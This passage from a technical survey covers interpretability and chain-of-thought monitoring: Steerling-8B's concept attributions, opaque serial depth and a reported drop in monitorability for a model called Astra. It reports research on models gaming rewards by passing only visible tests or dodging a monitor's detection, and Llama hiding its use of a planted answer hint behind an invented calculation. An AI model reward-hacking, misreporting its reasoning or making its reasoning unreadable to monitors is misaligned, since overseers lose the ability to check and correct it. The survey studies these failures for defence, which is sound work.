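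The announcement also reports that the concepts supply over 84% of the contributions to tokens' logits. The technical report's version of this measure is the sum of the absolute contributions from k and u, divided by the sum of all three absolute contributions. For "court" in the example, it is (3.6 + 2.0) / 8.0 = 70%, but the labelled concept alone supplies 45%. A high share can therefore come largely from unnamed concepts.

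Ignoring signs can also make the share misleading. If k adds 10 to a logit, u subtracts 10 and ε adds 2, the share is 91%, even though k and u cancel and the final logit of 2 equals ε's contribution.

### What exact attribution covers

Steerling-8B can break down the logit of each token it generates into an exact sum of contributions from up to 160 concepts and from ε. Guide Labs usually sums these contributions over a chunk, since the labels apply to chunks. A user can see which concepts raised a word's logit and calculate how halving one concept's contribution would change it, as long as everything else in the sum stays fixed. The contribution of ε is the part of the logit that the concepts don't explain. Probes and sparse autoencoders don't provide this breakdown by themselves.

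The calculation covers only the last linear step. It doesn't show how the 32 layers before that step computed h or why "legal text" became active. Suppose the model recommends signing a contract because the prompt contains a flattering description of the seller. The list might correctly include "contracts" and a persuasive tone without showing that the flattery changed the recommendation. Backpack models have a similar limit.

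To trace an output back to the prompt, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, a standard post-hoc method. The method starts at the mask's vector, moves towards a word's vector in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the output is along the way. Ismail and colleagues applied the same method to concept activations, so a user can follow a path from prompt words to concepts to output. The mask is a better starting point than an arbitrary blank because the model was often trained on masked words. But it wasn't trained on vectors partway between a mask and a word, so tracing back to the prompt is less exact than the step from concepts to output.

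Predictions about interventions are also exact for only one generation step. If changing a concept makes the model choose a different word, that word affects the hidden states at later steps. When Guide Labs steers the model, it usually adds a concept's vector to the hidden states of earlier layers. The effect passes through the nonlinear layers that follow, so the formula for the logits can't predict it.

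### The objection to training on interpretability signals

A forum post with the same title as the release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's activations to match labelled concepts could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce those signals without the internal processes they are supposed to reveal.

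This danger is greatest when training penalises a particular reading. If developers trained a model to lower its "deception" score, it might learn to deceive in ways the score doesn't detect. Steerling-8B's concept loss penalises readings that are too low as well as too high, and its labels describe text rather than the model's aims, so the loss creates no particular pressure to hide anything. The objection would be much stronger if developers later trained the model to keep certain concepts inactive.

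Guide Labs' reply is, in effect, its definition of inherent interpretability, which has five conditions. The table compares them with the released design.

| Condition | What it requires | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables are part of the computation that produces the output | They are in the sum, but ε cancels them unless it stays fixed |
| Agreement | The scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance | Exact for the last linear step |
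| Validity | Training prepared the model for the intervention | Masked words throughout; steering only from mid-training |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes | Trained names for a quarter of the concepts, with leakage possible |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Over 84%, including the unlabelled concepts |

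The first three conditions answer the literal objection. Changing a concept while holding ε fixed changes the logits by an amount that can be calculated beforehand, so the concept has a causal effect. But the conditions don't limit what u and ε can carry. The transformer could reach its decision using unlabelled information, while the labelled concepts accurately describe the topic of the text and contribute to the choice of words.

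The 84% figure includes all the concepts, but only the labelled ones have names from training. A figure for the labelled concepts alone would better measure how much of the output people can read. Guide Labs presents Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* as a first step that gives a language model an inspectable interface without making it fully transparent.

To help assess the objection, Guide Labs could adapt Park's shuffling test for image classifiers by retraining a small model with the concept labels shuffled among the chunks. With ε in place, the model might write almost as well as before, and its attributions would still add up exactly. If the labelled concepts' share of the logits also stayed the same, that share would be poor evidence that the model relies on what the concepts mean.

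## Written reasoning as the monitored variable

Steerling-8B's concepts describe what the model is about to write, but not the calculation that led to it. Many language models write part of that calculation down before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, works through the problem step by step, and the rest of the output builds on it. People can read it without concept labels, and developers often have a second language model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs.

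### What has to pass through the text

The chain of thought works as a bottleneck because of the order in which a transformer computes, though nobody designed it as one. Each layer can read from the layers below it, at its own position and at earlier ones, but never from the layers above. If layer 30 of a 32-layer model works out an intermediate result, layers 31 and 32 can use it at the same position and at later ones, but the first 30 layers can't. The model can pass the result to those layers only by writing it down, because each written token enters at the bottom of the stack.

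A model has to write some intermediate results into the text when a calculation has too many dependent steps for one pass through its layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, bases part of its case for monitoring on this argument.

The text is still only a side input, because the model can also attend to the prompt when it answers, and to the hidden states it stored while reading the prompt and writing the reasoning. Those hidden states hold no information beyond the prompt and the text, since the network computes them from those two, but each can hold the result of up to a full pass of unwritten computation. How far the text restricts the output therefore depends on the task, since the model needs the text to reach an answer that takes a hundred passes but not one it can find in a single pass.

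### When reasoning helps a monitor

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* calls the prompt X, the reasoning Z and the output O. It adds Y, the property of the output that a monitor should detect, such as whether a program solves the task or only passes the known tests. The benefit of reading the reasoning, δ, is the best accuracy anyone could reach from X and Z minus the best accuracy from X alone. With information in nats, the paper proves that

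I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

I(O;Z|X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who has already read the prompt. If it is zero, both terms on the right of the first line are also zero, because neither can be negative, so δ is zero. The reasoning can therefore help only if I(O;Z|X) is above zero.

A positive I(O;Z|X) is not sufficient for monitoring Y, because the reasoning may reveal only something about the output that is unrelated to Y. Suppose a program uses either a loop or recursion, and either solves the whole task or only passes the known tests, with all four combinations equally common. Let Y be whether the program solves the whole task. If the reasoning determines only whether the program uses a loop or recursion, I(O;Z|X) is 1 bit but I(Y;Z|X) is zero, and a monitor predicting Y is right half the time whether or not it reads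 the reasoning. If the reasoning instead determined only Y, I(O;Z|X) would still be 1 bit, but a monitor that read the reasoning would always be right.

A positive value also doesn't show that the model used its reasoning, since text that justifies an answer the model had already chosen would also produce one. But if a model always writes the same reasoning for a given prompt, I(O;Z|X) is zero even when the answer depends entirely on that reasoning. The definition of δ assumes an ideal monitor that could work out the reasoning from the prompt. A real monitor can't, so reading the text may help it a great deal. The paper acknowledges that its analysis leaves out such computational advantages.

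Real monitors also make two kinds of error. They may wrongly predict the output that the reasoning will lead to, which the paper calls the information gap, or predict the output correctly but misclassify it, which the paper calls elicitation error. The paper predicts that elicitation error will account for most of the error with current models.

### Training reasoning to stay informative

The same paper tested whether training can keep reasoning useful to a monitor. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short Python programs. The prompt included two tests, and a third was hidden. The task reward depended only on the visible tests, so the model could earn it with a program that handled just those cases. In another task, a related model translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. The task reward required only that the result compile, so an empty statement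 could earn it. The monitor, another Qwen model, read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model being trained was taking a shortcut.

The researchers then added further rewards. A monitor reward paid the model when the monitor saw no shortcut. An oracle reward paid it when the monitor's judgement was correct, which requires knowing the truth. The paper's own proposal is an information reward that needs no such labels. The model answers each prompt 16 times, and the reward for an answer o with reasoning z is based on

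log p(o|z,x) − log (average of p(o|zₖ,x) over all 16 reasonings zₖ)

If a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the difference in log probability is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The difference is zero if the program is equally likely after any reasoning. The training method divides this difference by the answer's length and caps the reward.

| Reward | Python: monitor correct | Python: shortcuts | Python: solved | Lean: monitor correct | Lean: shortcuts | Lean: solved |
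|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Task + monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Task + monitor + oracle | 94.4% | 5.5% | 79.3% | 80.8% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| Task + monitor + information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Full check of the answer | 92.1% | 7.0% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 7.2% | 34.1% |

Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made the monitor much less accurate. On the Lean task, the monitor was already wrong most of the time when the reward didn't involve it. Reasoning can therefore stop matching the output even if nobody trains against a monitor. The information reward reversed much of the damage on both tasks and raised the share of problems solved.

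The monitor's accuracy depends on how common shortcuts are, so it should be compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. With the task reward alone, calling every Python program a shortcut would have been right 95.7% of the time, which is better than the monitor did. With the information reward, never reporting a shortcut would have been right 88.1% of the time, and the monitor was right 88.9% of the time. On the Lean task, the monitor did worse than such a constant guess in every row. The information reward clearly made shortcuts rarer, but these figures are weak evidence that it helped the monitor distinguish them from honest solutions.

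Ratings of the reasoning itself are more persuasive. A separate language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with the task reward alone, the information reward raised this score from 0.81 to 2.60 for Python and from 0.98 to 2.47 for Lean. Scores for how easy the text was to follow were close to 4 under every reward compared, including one that left the Lean monitor right only 0.8% of the time. Reasoning can therefore be easy to follow while omitting what determines the answer.

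The model could earn the information reward by copying its answer into the reasoning. On the Lean task, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete answer, but mostly as a draft that the model wrote before its final version. Removing copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

If the information reward is too strong, the model solves fewer problems. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, on hard science questions. It answered 81.6% correctly with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone. The gap is hard to interpret because models trained with the information reward scored 90% or more when the prompt also described how the grading worked.

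### How long a calculation can run unread

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much work a model can do between one written token and the next, which mutual information doesn't capture. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable point. To calculate it, they break the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that run in parallel count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

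The exact depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and finding it is usually impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds instead. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, or 11,662 at the maximum length. As the model writes more reasoning, the depth increases only through this small logarithmic term, because each written token is readable and the count restarts there.

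Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden state, S is the length of the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624.

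Suppose this model must solve a problem that takes k passes through the network, each needing the previous pass's result. It could write the intermediate results as tokens or feed its final hidden state back in as the next input. The table compares the two for k = 100.

| | Writes tokens | Passes vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent operations in total | 262,400 | 262,400 |
| Longest unreadable chain | 2,624 | 262,400 |
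| Capacity of each link | 17 bits per token | 65,536 bits |

Both versions can do the same amount of serial work, but only one has to write a token every 2,624 operations. The other version's unreadable chain grows by 2,624 operations with each pass. After seven passes it exceeds 17,000 operations, the upper limit Sheffield and colleagues give for today's open models with written reasoning.

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much serial computation a model could do between readable points. It doesn't measure how much a particular model does, and it ignores the amount of parallel computation. The readable points also don't have to explain anything. Steerling-8B would get a low score because it passes only tokens and masks from one generation step to the next, but those tokens are drafts of its answer and don't explain how the model reached it.

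### Why narrow channels can be unreadable

Any depth calculation depends on deciding what counts as readable, and a small capacity is not enough to make a channel readable. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a method called abstract chain of thought, which adds new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trains the model to reason with them. If there were 65,536 such symbols, each would carry at most 16 bits, less than an ordinary token. But like Fleuret's 16-bit codes, the symbols would take on whatever meanings helped lower the loss, and a person reading "symbol 40,112" would learn nothing from it. We can't detect this problem by measuring bits, because mutual information stays the same if we rename every symbol.

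Words are readable because models first learn them by predicting human text, which they do better when they use words as people do. On this basis, Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model learned to produce them from human-understandable material and developers have neither added outputs without such an origin nor changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. The new symbols fail this test, so their depth grows with every step, as it does for vectors.

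Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make its reasoning hard to follow, but the rule deliberately still counts the tokens as readable. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training begins, but a low depth guarantees only that long calculations pass through tokens that started out as language. To test separately whether people can still understand those tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving someone only the text and asking them questions about the model's reasoning to which the experimenters know the answers.

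The information reward has the same weakness, because it uses the model's own probabilities and so favours text that the model itself can use. A further experiment on simple equations rewarded the model when the monitor rejected its reasoning. The information estimate was by far the highest in a run where the monitor could not follow the reasoning, and that model also became much worse at solving the equations. The researchers suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, though they expect this to be harder.

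Sheffield and colleagues considered accepting any sufficiently narrow channel. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would count abstract symbols as readable. They also mention an argument that a very narrow channel could make text less readable, because a model would gain more by packing information into each token, but they are unsure how much weight to give it.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

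Developers can close the direct route from the prompt to the answer by removing the prompt before the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write their reasoning with the question in view and then answer with only the reasoning as input. The hidden states from the question are not carried over either, because the network starts afresh on the reasoning text, so information from the question can reach the answer only through that text.

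The same network writes the reasoning and the answer. Its reward is the log probability it assigns to the correct answer given its own reasoning, minus the log probability the original model assigns to that answer given the original model's reasoning. A penalty keeps the reasoning close to text the original model might have written. The reasoning is capped at 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task.

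Viteri and colleagues compared this with a model trained in the same way but allowed to see the question when answering. They damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters, and measured how much accuracy each model lost. The last column shows how many more percentage points the model without the question lost.

| Task | Before training | Answer from question and reasoning | Answer from reasoning alone | Extra loss when reasoning is damaged |
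|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 25.0 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% | 8.9 |

The cut lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with nearly all of the loss on MMLU and GSM8K. The training method may explain most of the loss on GSM8K, because a variant that left out one part of the training signal reached 62.2%. No variant came close to closing the 13-point gap on MMLU, where the model may gain more from rereading the question and its answer options than it does in arithmetic.

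The damage tests fit the serial-depth argument that seeing the prompt helps little when the answer takes more steps than the model can carry out in one pass. On science questions, the model that could see the question often still found the answer when its reasoning was damaged. On addition problems, both models depended on the written reasoning about equally. Replacing a fifth of its characters eliminated roughly half of each model's correct answers, even though one model could still see all 15 numbers.

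Even when the written reasoning is sufficient for the answer, the model may have found the answer another way. A multiple-choice answer with four options takes only 2 bits, while 150 tokens can carry more than 2,500. The model could settle on an answer while reading the question and then write a plausible argument for it. Viteri and colleagues consider this unlikely but don't claim to have ruled it out. They show that reasoning from a Llama model also helped Mistral, Phi and even the much weaker GPT-2 predict the answers, which they offer as evidence that the text means what it appears to mean. They have not yet tested how well people understand the reasoning.

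An earlier method by Lyu and colleagues, which Viteri and colleagues discuss, makes the last step easier to check. The model translates the question into code or another formal language, and an ordinary program runs the translation. This works only for questions that people can state formally.

Sheffield and colleagues describe another option, having a second system reword the reasoning after every few steps. This would tend to remove information that depends on the exact choice of words while preserving the meaning. Frequent rewording takes a lot of computation, because the model has to recompute its stored hidden states each time, and it can lower performance. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on reasoning from a stronger version, either in its original form or reworded. Performance was similar, which suggests that most of the useful content lay in the meaning.

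### Passing vectors instead of text

Other designers see the text as a limitation. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold thousands of times more information than one token, and a model that passes it on directly doesn't have to put each step into words. Reasoning in vectors is also easier to train. Choosing a token interrupts the calculation of how each weight affected the loss, which is why Viteri and colleagues needed reinforcement learning. With vectors, training can adjust the whole chain at once. Meta's COCONUT works this way, feeding the final hidden state back in as the next input.

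*Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) resembles Viteri and colleagues' method in that each step depends only on the one before, but it passes vectors between steps rather than text. The model learns from worked solutions and uses a random variable to represent choices that the problem leaves open. During training, an encoder sets this variable while reading the next step of the solution, so the model could learn to copy that step instead of reasoning, much as Fleuret's Free Transformer did when its codes could carry too much information. To prevent this, the training method pushes the variable to store only what the context can't supply.

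A model can also write text while passing vectors forward. Sheffield and colleagues count such models as very deep, because the longest unreadable chain of computation runs through the vectors however much the model writes. People could then read a complete chain of thought that the answer did not depend on.

Looped transformers are a milder case. They run some or all of their layers several times to produce each token, which multiplies the effective depth of those layers by the number of loops. A 60-layer model that runs all its layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. As Raschka points out, looping doesn't suppress written reasoning by itself. It may let the model write fewer intermediate steps, but making the model larger may do the same.

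### What laboratories said in 2026

This question became practical in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the response of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of written reasoning "a core goal".

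The reasoning nevertheless became harder to monitor. Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra controls its reasoning much better than its predecessor and can also do much more without any written reasoning.

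The cause is uncertain. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which they think plausibly explains part of the result. But depth doesn't seem to explain everything. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* measured the length of task that each model could complete without written reasoning at a 50% success rate. Astra's limit was about seven times GPT-4's and four times that of the next best OpenAI model. A fixed depth still limits the longest calculation a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the bottleneck restricts a model less as it learns to do more within that depth.

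The Google DeepMind researchers who defined opaque serial depth suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, want companies to publish the depth of their models. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that he believes broader measures are necessary. OpenAI's safety overview concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its written reasoning.

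## Built-in variables compared with analysis after training

People who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can study its hidden states instead. Most such methods work on models that have no built-in monitored variable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions and does nothing to divide hidden states into meaningful parts, while post-hoc methods assume such parts exist and try to recover them. Guide Labs concludes that the resulting explanations may not describe what the model uses to produce its output.

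The training loss does not directly reward readable structure, but such structure can still develop if it helps prediction. A model that continues contracts, recipes and love letters will predict better if its hidden states distinguish them. Only experiments can show how much readable structure an ordinary model has.

The second premise fits some methods better than others. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, so they predict the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear over that larger change. Methods that blank out words are reliable only if the model responds sensibly to blanks, which may never have appeared in its training. Copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observing the output requires much weaker assumptions. Even where both premises hold, they show only that an explanation may be wrong,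 so its usefulness depends heavily on how well researchers can check it.

### Probes and the information a model uses

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from a hidden state h. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples without changing the model. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects.

A probe can detect a property that the model does not use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, the second is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and the rest of the model uses only the second. A probe can identify French text correctly every time, but changing the first number never changes the output. Guide Labs cites experiments in which probes found such unused properties, and others in which probes did well on randomised embeddings.

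Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction is a better test, as long as the change stays within the normal range. As with CB-LLM's concept neurons, an effect at an extreme value doesn't show that the direction has much influence at ordinary values.

This gap matters less when the goal is only detection, because a probe that reliably detects dangerous requests is useful whether or not the model relies on the same information. The corresponding problem in built-in designs is leakage, where a concept variable affects the output but carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

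### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

A probe can find only what someone thought to label, while a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ + b

An encoder calculates the activations zⱼ, and training reduces the squared error while keeping most activations at zero. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it. The method assumes that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions, each as its own direction, with only a few active at once.

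Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data with known true directions. Each vector of 100 numbers combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some common and some rare. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common. The fourth recovered 43%.

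They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and compared them with three baselines. The first fixed the directions at random values, the second fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and the third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
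|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second measure, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. For the last, researchers swap features between two words and check that only the intended fact changes. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still write that Parisians speak French.

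High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the variables the model computes with. But the best overall baseline was only partly random. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could consist of 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 could capture a lot of real structure. The baselines with completely fixed parts explained only 58% and 60% of the variance and scored around 0.6 on causal editing. At one setting, however, fixed random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 at detecting a concept from one feature.

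Some of the tests are also too noisy to detect small differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the standard tests on a single autoencoder and found that two individual runs of the one-feature test must differ by 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap of 0.03 in the table is close to that limit. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, has a limit of 0.004, so repeating the comparison with it would be more informative. Autoencoders scored lower on two other popular tests the longer they trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

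An earlier experiment raised a similar worry. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that features from transformers with random weights seemed about as interpretable as features from trained ones. Participants in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, replied that many features of random networks respond to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. This doesn't fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, whose baselines also produced broader features, such as one for words expressing kindness.

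*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) provides better evidence for trained dictionaries. Shen used features to predict the outcomes of clinical trials and accepted a feature's name only if a second language model could use it to pick out the passages that activate the feature. With a random dictionary, Shen could name about half as large a share of the predictor's features as with a trained one. Even with the trained dictionary, only 1,772 of 11,082 proposed names passed the test.

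In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starts. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost always reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden state and predict the next token. Those that almost never reappeared had little effect and often responded to fragments of words. Even these covered much the same region of the space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to divide that region differently each time. An ordinary model therefore contains some reproducible structure that nobody trained it to have, which weakens the first premise.

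Finding the right direction still doesn't guarantee a usable variable. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports interventions, in artificial data, on every feature that closely matched a true direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of these features never became active when the property was present, so intervening on them did nothing. In a degraded autoencoder, the share was as high as 77%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

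### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Rerunning a sparse autoencoder can give different explanations of the same model. Retraining the model can change the correct explanation, because equally accurate models can reach their answers in different ways. If every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, one network may learn to recognise the animal's shape and another the grass, and both will label those photographs correctly. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that maps of which inputs mattered varied among models with nearly equal accuracy, most of all when the models started from different random weights.

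Two models that work differently should have different explanations. Problems arise when someone treats one model's explanation as a fact about the task, or assumes that a correction will still work after retraining.

Guide Labs addresses this by using the same concept list, mask for missing words and additive formula in every training run. This keeps the vocabulary of the explanations the same, but how much each concept contributes can still change. In the earlier example, the labelled concept supplied 3.6 of the 8.0 points in the logit of "court". After another training run it might supply only 1.0, with the residual term making up the difference. Guide Labs therefore says only that the interface stays the same across runs.

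A fixed vocabulary makes disagreements between runs easier to measure. Researchers can directly compare how much "legal text" contributed in two runs, whereas with sparse autoencoders they first have to work out which features correspond. A strict bottleneck can also reduce the disagreement. In Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment, two models trained from different random starts relied largely on the same concepts. Both label predictors had learned from the same true concepts, and neither model had a bypass that could contribute to the prediction.

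### What post-hoc analysis can reach

The strongest argument for analysis after training is that it works on models that already exist. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 without retraining either model. A built-in concept layer has to be part of training, so its developer must commit to it before knowing how useful it will be.

The loss of performance may be modest. Guide Labs trained models with and without concept modules over a thousandfold range of compute and found that the module caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence that a concept layer need not severely harm a model's performance. However, Steerling's residual term lets its output bypass the concepts, so the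 result is weak evidence of how much performance a strict bottleneck would lose.

Post-hoc analysis can also find things that no one thought to label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often gets decimal comparisons wrong, for instance by answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Researchers traced such errors to neurons associated with dates (9/11 comes after 9/9), and suppressing those neurons corrected the errors. Someone writing a concept list for arithmetic would be unlikely to include dates. Even if "date" were on the list for other reasons, a model with built-in variables could make the comparison through unlabelled ones, and researchers would need post-hoc methods to detect this. Shani, who favours designed concepts, warns that fixing them too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise learn.

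### Moving the bottleneck into the explainer

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, December 2025) puts a concept bottleneck in a separate model that explains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stays unchanged. An encoder reads Llama's hidden states at layer 15 and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts at each token. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question about the original model, such as whether it is using a shortcut. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many different questions.

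Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. Llama processed a passage, the encoder summarised its hidden states for 16 tokens, and the decoder predicted the next 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user. An automatic system named the concepts afterwards.

The concepts are a bottleneck for the explanation because the decoder can learn about Llama's hidden states only through them. The bottleneck isn't especially narrow, since the choice of 16 concepts can convey about 196 bits per token and the strength of each concept adds more. Llama's own output doesn't pass through the concepts, and Llama produces the same answer whether or not the encoder is running. The bottleneck therefore lets readers check which concepts an explanation came from, but not whether Llama used them.

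In one test, Huang and colleagues gave Llama a question about a large prime number together with a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often, and did so best with the bottleneck removed. The version with 16 concepts had some success only after the longest training run they tested.

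Another test used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. For requests disguised as a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts recognised the dangerous action in 50% of cases, while every other method scored below 30%. For a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the success rate. A bottleneck that makes an explainer's answers easier to check can thus also block information the explainer needs, which is the same trade-off as in a built-in design.

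In two further cases, the decoder's explanations agreed with its active concepts, but an intervention supports only the first explanation. On the decimal comparisons, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active more than 90% of the time. The earlier experiments, which intervened on date neurons, support this explanation. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder named legal liability about half the time, and a concept related to law was highly active in 48 of 50 cases. That concept's description also covers full stops, so the concept might be just as active on harmless prompts.

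### Descriptions in ordinary English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, use English instead of a dictionary of features. One language model, the verbaliser, describes a hidden state in a short text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both started as plain copies of the model under study, so the researchers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

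A description can be false even though the reconstruction has to pass through it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Kevin Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the description is true. For example, if the verbaliser swaps the words "agrees" and "refuses" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back, every reconstruction stays the same, but a person who reads the descriptions would believe the opposite of what happened.

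Denamganaï also tested what the descriptions reveal in practice, using about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from several candidates. In the easy version, the false accounts described other conversations. In the hard version, they changed one or two details of the true account. Scores are on a linear scale, where 0% is the performance of a monitor given shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect performance.

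For Qwen, monitors based on the autoencoder scored 58% to 74% on the easy version. On the hard version, a language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions convey what a conversation is about but lose most of its details. Private codes like the swapped words don't explain the failure, because for Qwen a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser did no worse.

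Denamganaï added the question of whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, because a monitor couldn't settle this by reading the conversation. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A simple linear probe with labelled examples detected the hint's role in the hidden state, but the descriptions, though fluent, never mentioned the hint.

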